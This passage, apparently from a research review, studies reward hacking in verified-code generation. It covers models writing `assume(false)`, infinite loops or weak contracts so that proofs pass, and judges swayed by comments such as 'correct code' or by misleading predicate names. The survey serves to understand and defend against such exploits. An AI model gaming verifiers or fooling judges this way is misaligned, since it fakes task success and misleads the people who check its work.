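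Programs that pass the filters join the pool of examples, together with the failed attempts that led to them, which show the model how to repair errors. Later calls to the model include examples drawn at random from the pool. This is selection rather than reinforcement learning, because emptying the pool would undo the model's improvement.

The final pool had 247 translated programs, about 45% of the originals. With these examples and the tree search, Llama solved 32.9% of the tasks in a verified version of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 11.8% for the same model with ordinary examples. The model had 256 attempts per task in both cases. People wrote the contracts for these tasks, so the model couldn't have raised its score by weakening them.

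### The three filters

The simplest filter is a list of string rules that reject a program if it contains certain Verus features, the most important being `assume(false)`. An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, which is useful when debugging a proof. Anything follows from a false claim, so any code after `assume(false)` verifies, no matter what it does. The rules also cover trivial preconditions and `#[verifier::external]`, which makes Verus skip a function.

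Another filter, the comparison model, is a language model that reads the Dafny program and its translation and judges whether they have the same preconditions and postconditions. The system samples 32 verdicts and rejects the translation if at least *r* of them are rejections. Suppose a single verdict rejects an unfaithful translation 20% of the time and a faithful one 5% of the time. With *r* = 1, the filter rejects 99.9% of unfaithful translations but also 81% of faithful ones. With *r* = 16, it rejects almost none of the unfaithful ones. These figures assume that the verdicts are independent. If the model overlooks a certain mistake every time, sampling more verdicts does not help.

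Comparing two contracts is easier than judging a specification against a docstring. The Dafny contract is formal, so the comparison model has no ambiguous prose to interpret and can check the two contracts clause by clause. Good results here would therefore be little evidence that a model can judge a specification against a requirement written in prose. The comparison also assumes that the Dafny contract is correct, and if that contract is too weak, a perfect translation of it will be too weak as well.

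Even so, the comparison model has to judge how much weakening of the contract is reasonable. Its prompt instructs it to ignore minor differences, including extra limits on the size of the input. Any such limit weakens the contract, because the program may then do anything on larger inputs. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the prompt allows a limit of 47 but not a limit of 5. The higher limit is justified because the 48th Fibonacci number doesn't fit in an unsigned 32-bit integer.

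The last filter, the exploit model, tries to satisfy the translated contract with a trivial program, usually one to five lines that return a constant or an empty array. The model gets 32 attempts, and if Verus verifies any of them, the system discards the translation. The prompt gives the example of a function that should compute a power of two but whose postcondition is `result == result`, which any number satisfies. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 579 successful exploits by the end, using these as examples for later attempts.

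The exploit model only proposes programs, and Verus checks whether they work, so a well-chosen name or comment can't change the result. Each rejection comes with a program that an engineer can read to see what is wrong with the contract.

### How one bad example multiplies

To test whether the filters were necessary, Aggarwal and colleagues ran the system without them on 100 DafnyBench programs. The system appeared to translate a large share of the programs, mainly because it had learned to write `assume(false)`. The statement appeared in only one program at first, but soon the model was using it in all of them, and the number of correct translations stopped growing.

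After debugging statements were banned, the model still cheated by writing trivial specifications and using a rarer debugging feature that permits infinite loops. A function that never finishes never returns a wrong result, so it can meet any postcondition. Other translations left only small gaps in the specification.

The paper's sampling rule helps to explain why one example is enough. Each call includes a random half of the pool, so a single bad program appears in about 128 of the 256 attempts at translating each new program. Suppose the model copies the trick only 2% of the time when it sees it. The chance that at least one of those 128 attempts copies it is

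1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%.

An attempt that copies `assume(false)` will verify if it is otherwise valid Verus, and it then joins the pool. `assume(false)` spreads faster than a correct translation because it works on every program, while a correct translation mostly helps with programs that resemble it.

The experiment removed all three filters together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. String rules are enough to catch `assume(false)`, but they can't recognise a postcondition that is valid and looks harmless but is too weak. The exploit model and the comparison model are used to catch those.

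### What an exploit search misses

One of the paper's own examples of a successful translation has the wrong specification. The Dafny program computes a sequence that starts with R(0) = 0. After that, R(n) is R(n−1) − n if R(n−1) is greater than n, and R(n−1) + n otherwise. The Verus translation instead requires the result to equal n(n+1)/2, the sum of the whole numbers up to n. The two agree only for the first few values:

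| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(n), from the Dafny program | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| n(n+1)/2, from the translation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 |

The translated contract is both too weak and too strong, since it allows 4 → 10 and forbids 4 → 2. A string rule would flag nothing in it, and no constant satisfies it. The comparison model should have caught the error, because the two postconditions are plainly different, but apparently it didn't.

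An exploit search finds contracts that a trivial program can meet. It doesn't test whether a contract is faithful, and the two questions can have different answers:

| Contract | Trivial program that meets it | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting: output in order | return an empty list | rightly rejected |
| Maximum: result at least as large as every element, unbounded integers | none | wrongly kept |
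| R(n): result equals n(n+1)/2 | no constant works | wrongly kept |
| Sorting: strictly increasing, same multiset | none, because no program can meet it | wrongly kept |
| Area of a rectangle: result equals a × b | return a × b | wrongly rejected |

The contract for the maximum is the incomplete one from *SpecRL*. Returning the sum of the elements meets it, but that requires a loop and an invariant, more than the exploit model normally tries. Small details of the language can make the exploit easier. If the elements are 32-bit integers, a program can satisfy the contract in one line by returning the largest 32-bit integer.

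This method cannot detect contracts that are too strong, because strengthening a contract only makes it harder to exploit. AlphaVerus partly protects against them by filtering a translation only after its code has passed verification, which already rules out contracts that no program can meet. A developer who ran the same search on specifications without programs would keep the impossible ones.

The rectangle example shows the opposite mistake. An exploit search can reject a faithful contract when the requirement really does have a one-line solution. This may be acceptable for a training set, since a model learns little from very easy tasks, but it would make the search a bad way to check a user's specification.

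A failed search doesn't prove that no exploit exists. If the model has a 5% chance of finding a working exploit on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 32 attempts will all fail 19% of the time.

### Where the contracts in Tan's experiment came from

Tan's experiment with reinforcement learning in Dafny shows what can happen when contracts like these reach a training set. His policy couldn't change the contracts, which came from a large collection that Tan had helped to build. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) describe the collection in *A benchmark for vericoding*, "vericoding" being their word for generating verified code from a formal specification. The tasks in Tan's first run started as problems in APPS, a set of Python programming exercises described in ordinary language. A language model translated them into Dafny in what Bursuc and colleagues call a generator-vs-judge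 game. They also used a language model to compare translated specifications with their sources, to catch tricks such as replacing a complicated postcondition with `true`. So a model judge had probably checked Tan's contracts before he trained on them, though the reward itself used no judge.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the translations by hand and found a few that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost information in translation, and others came from human-written specifications that were already incomplete. They also read five successful solutions for each language and data source. Roughly 9% of these had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations.

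These percentages describe successful solutions, and weak contracts probably make up a smaller share of the whole benchmark because they are easier to meet. If a tenth of the contracts are weak, and a model meets 90% of those but only 10% of the others, half of its successes come from weak contracts. Training on successes has the same bias, whether they are used as examples in a prompt, as in AlphaVerus, or are rewarded.

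Tan seems to have used the APPS tasks as they stood before the benchmark's final checks. His 618 training tasks and 265 held-out tasks add up to 883, the number of Dafny tasks Bursuc and colleagues generated from APPS. Checks on compilation, formatting and quality then reduced that number to 677. Those checks were largely for technical faults and near-duplicates, so they wouldn't have removed every weak contract.

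### What the policy learned from them

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. Tan reports in the abstract that "verified reward" rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures are average rewards that include partial credit for compiling. An average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the answers verified. By the end of training, the held-out average had fallen to 0.539 while the average on training tasks had reached 0.752, which Tan takes as a sign of overfitting.

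That is a surprisingly good result for a model of this size. In tests by Bursuc and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36.9% of the screened APPS tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 66.6%. Both had five attempts at each task, while Tan's policy had one. The task sets differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give some reason to suspect that the policy had found an easier way to score well than writing correct programs.

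The logged answers are consistent with this. Verified answers were often very short, and the policy settled on the same few templates during training. Tan also thinks the reward of 0.1 for compiling encouraged the policy to produce safe templates that compile but prove nothing.

Farm-area, the task with the revealing helper function, has a different fault. Its contract gives away the solution, a problem Tan calls specification leakage. The contract defines a function `RemainingFarmArea`, which computes a·b − a − b + 1, and requires the result to equal that function's value. If the formula is right, the contract is faithful, and a program that just calls the function is correct for every input. A perfect faithfulness judge should approve this contract, but a developer would still want to keep it out of the training set.

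Programmers can partly prevent leakage in Dafny by marking a function as ghost, so that specifications and proofs can use it but running code can't. Bursuc and colleagues used ghost functions for this purpose, but `RemainingFarmArea` was an ordinary function, so the policy could call it. Even if it had been ghost, the policy could have copied its formula.

### Removing the vulnerable tasks

Tan filtered the tasks using scores from Claude Opus 4.5, keeping those that scored at least 2 out of 3 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. He also limited the leakage score, but allowed it to be above zero to tolerate some errors in the specifications. He didn't run an exploit search, which would have caught the `result >= 0` contract at once.

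APPS tasks had the lowest survival rate, with 196 of 677 (29%) kept, compared with 58% of the tasks from all other sources. This doesn't mean that 71% of the APPS contracts were unfaithful, because some of the rejected tasks may have been too easy. We also don't know how many weak contracts Opus let through, since there are no human labels to compare with the scores.

Training on the remaining tasks went much less well:

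| Run | Before training | Best held-out result | Final held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, original APPS tasks, average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| 7B model, filtered tasks, average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| 30B model, filtered tasks, share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

Tan's abstract describes the last two final results as an improvement in the "verified pass rate" from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 9.7% is also an average reward that includes partial credit. A policy whose answers all compiled but never verified would score 10%, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from 0 to 9.7%. The 31.1% comes from a larger model that had four attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between them. Tan acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback. In the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt,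 before the model received any feedback. The fairer comparison is with the same 30B model before training, which solved 5.4%.

Removing weak contracts also removed much of what the policy could learn from, because GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards. If each answer verifies with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *K* answers contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

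With groups of eight and the starting rewards of 0.022 and 0.003 as upper limits on *p*, this gives at most 16% of groups for the original tasks and 2.4% for the filtered ones. Partial credit for compiling creates some more differences between answers, but those only teach the policy to write code that compiles. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful and the learning problem harder.

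The same calculation suggests that weak contracts have the most influence early in training. A model that can hardly ever prove a real program correct will sometimes, by chance, write one that just returns 0. If the contract allows that, the program is the only success in its group. Most groups for the harder tasks contain no successes, so even a small share of weak contracts could account for a large share of the first successes the policy learns from.

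## Names and comments that change a judge's verdict

The training set for Tan's policy included weak contracts. A policy that writes its own contracts also chooses the names and comments in them, and these can make a weak contract look complete to a judge.

### A predicate called IsSortedPermutation

Take the requirement "sort a list of integers" again. This time the policy puts the postcondition into a predicate, a named function that is either true or false:

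```
// r contains exactly the elements of s, each as many times
// as it occurs in s, in ascending order.
ghost predicate IsSortedPermutation(s: seq<int>, r: seq<int>)
{
  |r| == |s| &&
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
}

method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures IsSortedPermutation(s, r)
{
  r := seq(|s|, i => 0);
}
```

The body of the predicate checks that the result `r` has the right length and is sorted, but it never compares the elements of `r` with those of `s`. The method therefore satisfies the contract by returning a list of zeros as long as its input. For example, it returns [0, 0] for [3, 1].

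Dafny ignores the comment and proves the postcondition from the predicate's body, so the proof would be the same if the policy had called the predicate `P`. A judge reads the body together with a comment that restates the full requirement and a name that summarizes it. To reject the contract, the judge has to notice that the body lacks a condition that both the name and the comment suggest is there. If the pipeline shows the judge only the method's header, the judge sees the predicate's name but not its body or the comment.

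Relying on names is usually reasonable, because programmers mostly choose names that describe what their code does. A model trained on their code learns that names predict behaviour. A reward can break that connection, because when the policy weakens the body, a good name can limit the fall in the chance of approval, *a*, without changing the chance of a proof, *p*.

### Edits that leave the program unchanged

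Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how much such text matters in ordinary code. For each of five programming languages they took 200 beginner contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by a person, and removed all comments. Six models judged whether each of the 2,000 programs solved its task, before and after edits that didn't change what the program did. These are the results for four of the judges on the 200 incorrect Python programs:

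| Edit | GPT-4o accepts | Gemini 2.0 Flash accepts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepts | Llama 3.1 70B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 49.0% | 48.2% | 34.7% | 41.9% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2% | 39.8% | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 29.0% | 32.2% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| Comments describing the task wrongly | 17.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 7.0% |
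| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 44.6% | 48.2% | 31.0% | 18.1% |
| One unused function added | 32.8% | 43.2% | 19.8% | 17.2% |

With 200 programs, a change of two or three points could be due to chance, so the comment about an expert author may have had no effect. The comment "correct code" clearly had one, raising acceptance of wrong programs by about 12 to 25 points. It also raised acceptance of correct programs, from 49.0% to 83.3% for Llama, whose overall accuracy on Python rose from 66% to 71%. The comment mainly made the judges more lenient, which a benchmark that reports only accuracy could hide or even show as an improvement.

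The comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect on correct programs. GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of the correct Python programs without them and 60.5% with them, apparently because it took the comments as evidence of what the code did. The comment above `IsSortedPermutation` describes the task correctly, but the code below it is wrong. Moon and colleagues didn't test that combination, but it seems likely to raise acceptance for the same reason.

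It is harder to explain why meaningless names helped. In a follow-up with Gemini on Python, one-letter names lowered acceptance, while names of two or more letters raised it, and longer names raised it more. Adding more unused functions also raised acceptance, and with eight of them Gemini accepted 53.4% of the wrong programs. The judges may have been responding partly to length.

### Names borrowed from another function

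In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a task much like a faithfulness judge's, using 600 code samples. They changed only the names defined within each snippet, replacing them either with neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` or with names from an unrelated function. In one test, the model answered whether a description matched the code. In another, it chose between the correct description and a description of the function the borrowed names came from.

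| Model | Test | Original names | Neutral names | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | accepts the correct description | 87.9% | 75.1% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | accepts the correct description | 81.0% | 70.7% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | accepts the correct description | 76.5% | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | chooses the correct description | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | chooses the correct description | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
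| GPT-4o-mini | chooses the correct description | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The choice test is the better evidence that names can mislead a model. The models almost always chose the correct description when the names were neutral, so the code contained enough information to identify it. With borrowed names, they chose the description that fitted the names in 21% to 27% of cases.

Function names seem to matter most. In tests that changed one name at a time, changing the function's name lowered the quality of the models' summaries more than changing the name of a parameter or local variable, even though the function's name appeared only about once per snippet. A false description is therefore especially effective in a predicate's name.

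Names mattered less when nearby code made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable that could be determined from the surrounding lines, and changing the variable's name changed accuracy by at most about three points. The body of `IsSortedPermutation` is also nearby and easy to read, but a judge has to notice that something is missing to find the fault.

### Earlier scores and preferred vocabulary

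Text outside the code can also influence a verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two programs and added notes about them to the prompt. One note described the first as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia" and the second as plain. With notes of this kind, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing generated tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51%. A policy can't normally write the judge's prompt, but it can put similar claims in a comment.

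An earlier judge's score can have a similar effect, which matters in pipelines that send a rejected specification back for repair and then judge it again. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt labelled the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4. Across about 185,000 valid scores, seven of the eight models scored the texts lower with this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points.

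The effect was much weaker for code review, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. The earlier scores were all failing ones, so the experiment suggests that a faithful specification could score lower because an earlier draft was rejected, but it doesn't show that a fake high score would win approval.

In a second experiment, which used labels that people had checked, GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. The simplest remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, did this when it had a stronger judge re-audit 2,000 specifications. About half failed at least one of the judge's checks.

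In one case, an optimiser found a judge's preferences without help from a researcher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model reviews contract clauses and another, the optimiser, rewrites the reviewer's instructions to raise the reviewer's score. A judge compared the reviewer's explanations with those of human experts and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer got no better at finding defects.

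This was a search over prompts that never changed the model's weights, so it was not reinforcement learning. The figures are also weak evidence of the effect's size. The test sets that used this kind of judge had at most 19 cases each, and no single set that small can produce both percentages, so the two rates may cover different cases. Still, the optimiser had only a score to guide it, as a policy does in training.

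### Would a policy learn this?

None of these studies found that a policy trained by reinforcement learning learned to win approval with names or comments. Researchers chose the edits in every study except Wahi's, where an optimiser did. The closest result comes from Huang and colleagues, whose policy copied the problem's prose into its answers when nothing checked that they compiled. But this prose replaced the Lean statement entirely, rather than appearing in its names or comments.

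The experiments also used ordinary code, not contracts or theorem statements. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026) obscures names in Lean, but it tests models that write proofs, not judges. The nearest evidence on judges comes from Amster and colleagues, who rewrote formal statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a list of such harmless rewrites in its prompt, accepted 70% to 92% of the original faithful statements, depending on the language, but only 64% to 82% of the rewritten ones. So the form of a statement can still affect a 2026 judge. But those edits changed the formulas, and extra logical symbols may make a statement harder to read.

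Newer models may be harder to mislead. *MathAdv* (2026) tested models on Lean "junk theorems", which look wrong or surprising but are true because of technical conventions, such as the value Lean assigns to the first element of an empty list. Human graders gave GPT-5.5 full marks for explaining the tricks. But the model was asked directly what each theorem meant, and the test wasn't about misleading names. The evidence on names is less reassuring. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) links misleading names to confident errors by reasoning models, so a judge's confidence may not be a reliable sign that its verdict is right.

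There is also reason to expect this problem even if the policy never learns to name predicates deceptively, because language models give them descriptive names by default. Training can favour weaker predicate bodies, which are easier to prove, while the names stay the same. In FormaRL's output, the hypothesis `h_f_holomorphic` had an accurate name but an impossible formula, although nothing shows that training caused the mismatch.

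Even a moderate effect could be enough to make a weak contract the better choice for the policy. In the earlier sorting illustration, the full contract had a 30% chance of proof and an expected reward of 0.285. Suppose the policy can always prove a weak contract, and the judge accepts it 19.3% of the time, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate for wrong Python programs. The weak contract's expected reward is then 0.193, so the full contract is better. If a comment raises acceptance to 34.7%, as "correct code" did, the weak contract's expected reward rises to 0.347. The same comment can't raise the full contract's expected reward above 0.30, even if the judge always approves it.

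### Telling the judge to ignore it

The easiest countermeasure is to instruct the judge. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* and *Beyond Compilation* use nearly identical judge prompts, and at least the first paper's prompt sets a policy on auxiliary definitions, described there as "lenient but not allowing cheating". Its authors evidently saw that a translation could hide a fault in a helper definition.

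Instructions of this sort have had mixed results in other studies. Shen and colleagues told models that names might be altered and asked them to substitute neutral ones before summarising the code. This recovered only part of the loss from borrowed names. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning to disregard earlier scores prevented the loss of accuracy on the labelled messages, but didn't reduce the fall in numerical scores on the one text where they tried it.

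A warning can also make a judge worse at recognising good work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges texts together with an incomplete record about them. The record made the judges miss problems they had caught from the texts alone. When the prompt warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges caught most of these problems again, but they also raised false alarms again. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, rather than checking it against the texts.

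Moon and colleagues had the judge write test cases before giving its verdict. For Gemini on Python, this cut the effect of the comment "correct code" on wrong programs from 11.7 points to 6.7. The judge also accepted fewer correct, unedited programs, down from 79.7% to 63.8%.

### Removing the text

A pipeline can instead remove the misleading text before the judge sees it. Comments are the easiest to remove, and Huang and colleagues already did so in FormaRL. Moon and colleagues' unedited programs had no comments, so stripping the added comments would lower Claude's acceptance of wrong programs from 34.7% back to 19.3%, the figure in the first row of their table. Stripping also removes accurate comments, such as a note that an amount is in cents.

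Stripping the comment from the sorting contract leaves the name `IsSortedPermutation`. Changing the name to `P0` removes the false description, but renaming also removes information that a judge can legitimately use. In Shen and colleagues' matching test, neutral names lowered acceptance of correct descriptions by 10 to 17 points. The mismatched descriptions in that test were unrelated to the code, and the models rejected nearly all of them with either the original or the neutral names, so the test can't show whether renaming helps judges catch subtle faults.

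Renaming also makes the judge reject more of the faithful contracts, which matters when its verdict is used as a reward. GPT-4o-mini's acceptance of correct descriptions fell by about 22% in relative terms. If its acceptance of faithful contracts fell by the same proportion, renaming would reduce the incentive to write weak contracts only if acceptance of those fell by more than 22%. The choice of placeholder matters too, since long random names made Moon and colleagues' judges more lenient.

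Some names have to stay because nothing else connects the formula to the requirement. In temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time, a symbol such as `door_open` often has no definition. If a pipeline renames it `p0`, the judge can't determine what it refers to. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore has its judges accept a renamed predicate only if the new name is a clear alias for something in the input.

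When a predicate does have a definition, a program can substitute the body for the name. The sorting contract becomes:

```
  ensures |r| == |s| &&
          forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

This keeps the whole formal meaning, but no name or other part of the contract now suggests that `r` is a permutation of `s`. The judge still has to notice that the permutation condition is missing.

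Expansion becomes impractical when definitions are deeply nested. If each of ten predicates uses the next one twice, full expansion produces 1,024 copies of the last body. A recursive function can't be fully expanded, because its body calls the function again. Expanding Lean's standard library definitions would turn familiar concepts into long technical formulas. A workable compromise is to expand only short definitions that the policy wrote, give its recursive ones neutral names and show their bodies, and leave library names alone. The pipeline must then check that each library name refers to the library, since a policy could define its own version of a familiar concept under the same name.

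## Verus-SpecGym: weak specifications that a strong judge accepts

A contract can look complete without a misleading name or comment, simply because it has several clauses and each of them is correct. Here is a sorting contract with three clauses:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures |r| == |s|
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in s
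```

The result must have the input's length, be in order and contain only elements of the input. Every correct sorting method meets all three conditions, but so does a method that just repeats the first element. For [3, 1, 2], the contract allows [1, 1, 1]. A fourth clause rules this out by requiring every input element to appear in the result:

```
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x in r
```

The contract now allows only the output [1, 2, 3] for the input [3, 1, 2]. But for [1, 1, 2] it still allows [1, 2, 2], because `in` checks only whether a value is present, not how many times it appears.

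The number of copies of each value determines an ordered result, so we can count the results that each contract allows. If the input has *n* elements and *k* distinct values, the three clauses allow C(n+k−1, n) results and the four clauses allow C(n−1, k−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Input | Results allowed by three clauses | Results allowed by four clauses | Correct results |
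|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 1, 2] | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ten elements, five distinct values | 1,001 | 126 | 1 |

The four-clause contract is exact for every input without repeated elements, so someone who tries it on a typical example will find nothing wrong. An exploit search like the one in AlphaVerus would probably miss the fault too, since no very short program meets the contract. A judge that compares each clause with the requirement will find every clause correct. To reject the contract, the judge has to work out which wrong results the clauses together still allow.

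### Running a specification on test cases

Measuring how often a capable model misses such faults requires many specifications and a way to check them without a judge. Agarwal and colleagues released both in May 2026. In their environment, Verus-SpecGym, a model is given a problem from the programming contest site Codeforces and must write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The benchmark has 581 problems.

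Verus specifications are logical formulas, which a computer can't normally run. For each test case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove either that the specification accepts it or that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the formulas into ordinary Rust code and runs them. For example, a condition on every position in a list becomes a loop over the list. This works only if each such condition covers a limited range, but the restriction rarely makes a task impossible. For at least 86% of the problems, some model wrote a specification that passed every test.

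The tests are of four kinds. The paper illustrates them with a simpler task, finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 if the number isn't there:

| Kind of test | Example | A fault that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input, which the precondition must accept | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | the precondition forbids repeated elements |
| Invalid input, which the precondition must reject | [3, 2, 3] | the precondition doesn't require a sorted list |
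| Correct output, which the postcondition must accept | −1 when searching for 24 | the postcondition doesn't allow "not found" |
| Wrong output, which the postcondition must reject | position 3 when searching for 20 | the postcondition allows any matching position |

Codeforces's official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the cases that a specification must reject come from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, the input becomes a test for the precondition. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, that answer becomes a test for the postcondition. These wrong answers are useful because they come from programs that looked correct. On average, each problem has 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs.

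Agarwal and colleagues tested six models as agents that could run Verus and revise their work, with limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The agents saw only three sample tests, all cases that a specification should accept.

| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test that it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
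| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the two columns consists of specifications that accept everything they should but also something they shouldn't. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the gap is 19 points, or about 109 specifications. The three weakest models often failed simply because their specifications didn't compile.

Many of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures can't be explained by the difficulty of the programming problem. The researchers had it write Python programs for 187 of the problems on which its specification had failed, and it solved 153. Over three runs, it wrote a passing specification at least once for 439 problems but all three times for only 202, so it wrote both passing and failing specifications for 237 problems. GRPO would learn from mixed groups like these, provided the reward was higher for the passing specifications.

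### Three faulty specifications

One problem is to split the whole numbers from *l* to *r* into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition requires the two numbers in each pair to be in the range, different, and not both even. It also requires the right number of pairs, with no number used twice. Every correct answer meets these conditions, but some wrong answers do too, because two numbers can share a divisor other than 2. For the range 3 to 6, the postcondition accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

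This fault would also make a proof easier. A correct program can pair consecutive numbers, such as 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. The verifier can immediately confirm that one number in each pair is odd, but it needs an extra argument to confirm that the two have no common divisor greater than 1. Rewarding a policy for proofs could therefore push it towards the weaker condition.

Another kind of fault concerns what the program may assume about its input. One problem gives *n* rectangles, guarantees that some *n* − 1 of them share a point, and asks for such a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that check that the coordinates are in range but omit the guarantee. These preconditions accept three rectangles that don't touch one another, for which no correct answer exists. Agarwal and colleagues call such a precondition too weak, but it makes the specification too strong,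 since a program must handle inputs that it should never receive. If the postcondition were right, no program could be proved correct against this specification, so a policy would gain nothing from the mistake.

The last case is a postcondition that rejects correct outputs. The task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie in at least one of several circles centred on a line. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition that computes the count by building intervals, sorting them, merging them and adding up their lengths. It rejects the correct answer of 13 for a circle of radius 2 at position 0 and another of radius 1 at position 1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test with a simpler definition that finds the circle that reaches highest at each horizontal position.

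The paper classifies Gemini's postcondition as too strong, but it is probably also too weak. It requires the output to equal one computed number, so when that number is wrong, it rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong number. The tests would show that it is too weak only if a contestant's program had printed that same wrong number.

### GPT-5.3-Codex judges its own specifications

Agarwal and colleagues then used GPT-5.3-Codex as a faithfulness judge for the 527 of its own specifications that compiled. They gave the judge the problem statement, a few of the original tests with their Verus versions, and the specification.

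| | Passed every test | Failed a test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 | 359 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 | 168 |
| Total | 336 | 191 | 527 |

The judge accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that failed a test, a false-positive rate of 25.7%. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed, or 7.7%.

A specification can pass every test and still be unfaithful, as the four-clause sorting contract does when tested only on lists without repeats. Some of the 310 approvals may therefore be mistakes, and some of the 26 rejections may be correct. The 49 false approvals are more certain, because each of those specifications gives the wrong result on a known test case.

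The paper doesn't break the 49 down by type of fault, so we can't tell how many were too weak. The scores above suggest that, of the 191 failing specifications the judge faced, about 109 accepted every test case they should have, so their only detected fault was accepting an invalid input or a wrong output. The other 82 or so rejected something valid.

The model also judged only its own work. If it misread a problem when writing the specification, it may have misread it the same way when judging. The experiment had no second judge, so we can't separate this effect from the general difficulty of the task. A training pipeline that uses copies of one model as both policy and judge would have the same weakness.

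Another specification suggests how a judge might miss a fault, although the paper doesn't report the judge's verdict on it. The problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function that compares two rectangles by this ratio, but the postcondition never calls it, so the postcondition accepts any rectangle the sticks can form, including a 9 by 15 one where a square was possible. A judge that sees the right comparison in the text could assume that the postcondition uses it. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, unused functions made some judges more likely to accept wrong code.

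### What the error rate means for training

Of the 359 specifications that the judge approved, 49 were unfaithful, or 14%. As with CriticLean's critic, this share depends on how many of the candidates were faithful to begin with, which was 64% in this experiment. Let *q* be the faithful share of the candidates, and suppose the judge continues to accept 92.3% of faithful specifications and 25.7% of unfaithful ones. The unfaithful share of its approvals is then

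0.257 × (1 − q) / (0.257 × (1 − q) + 0.923 × q).

| Faithful share of candidates | Unfaithful share of approvals |
|---|---|
| 64% | 14% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 10% | 71% |

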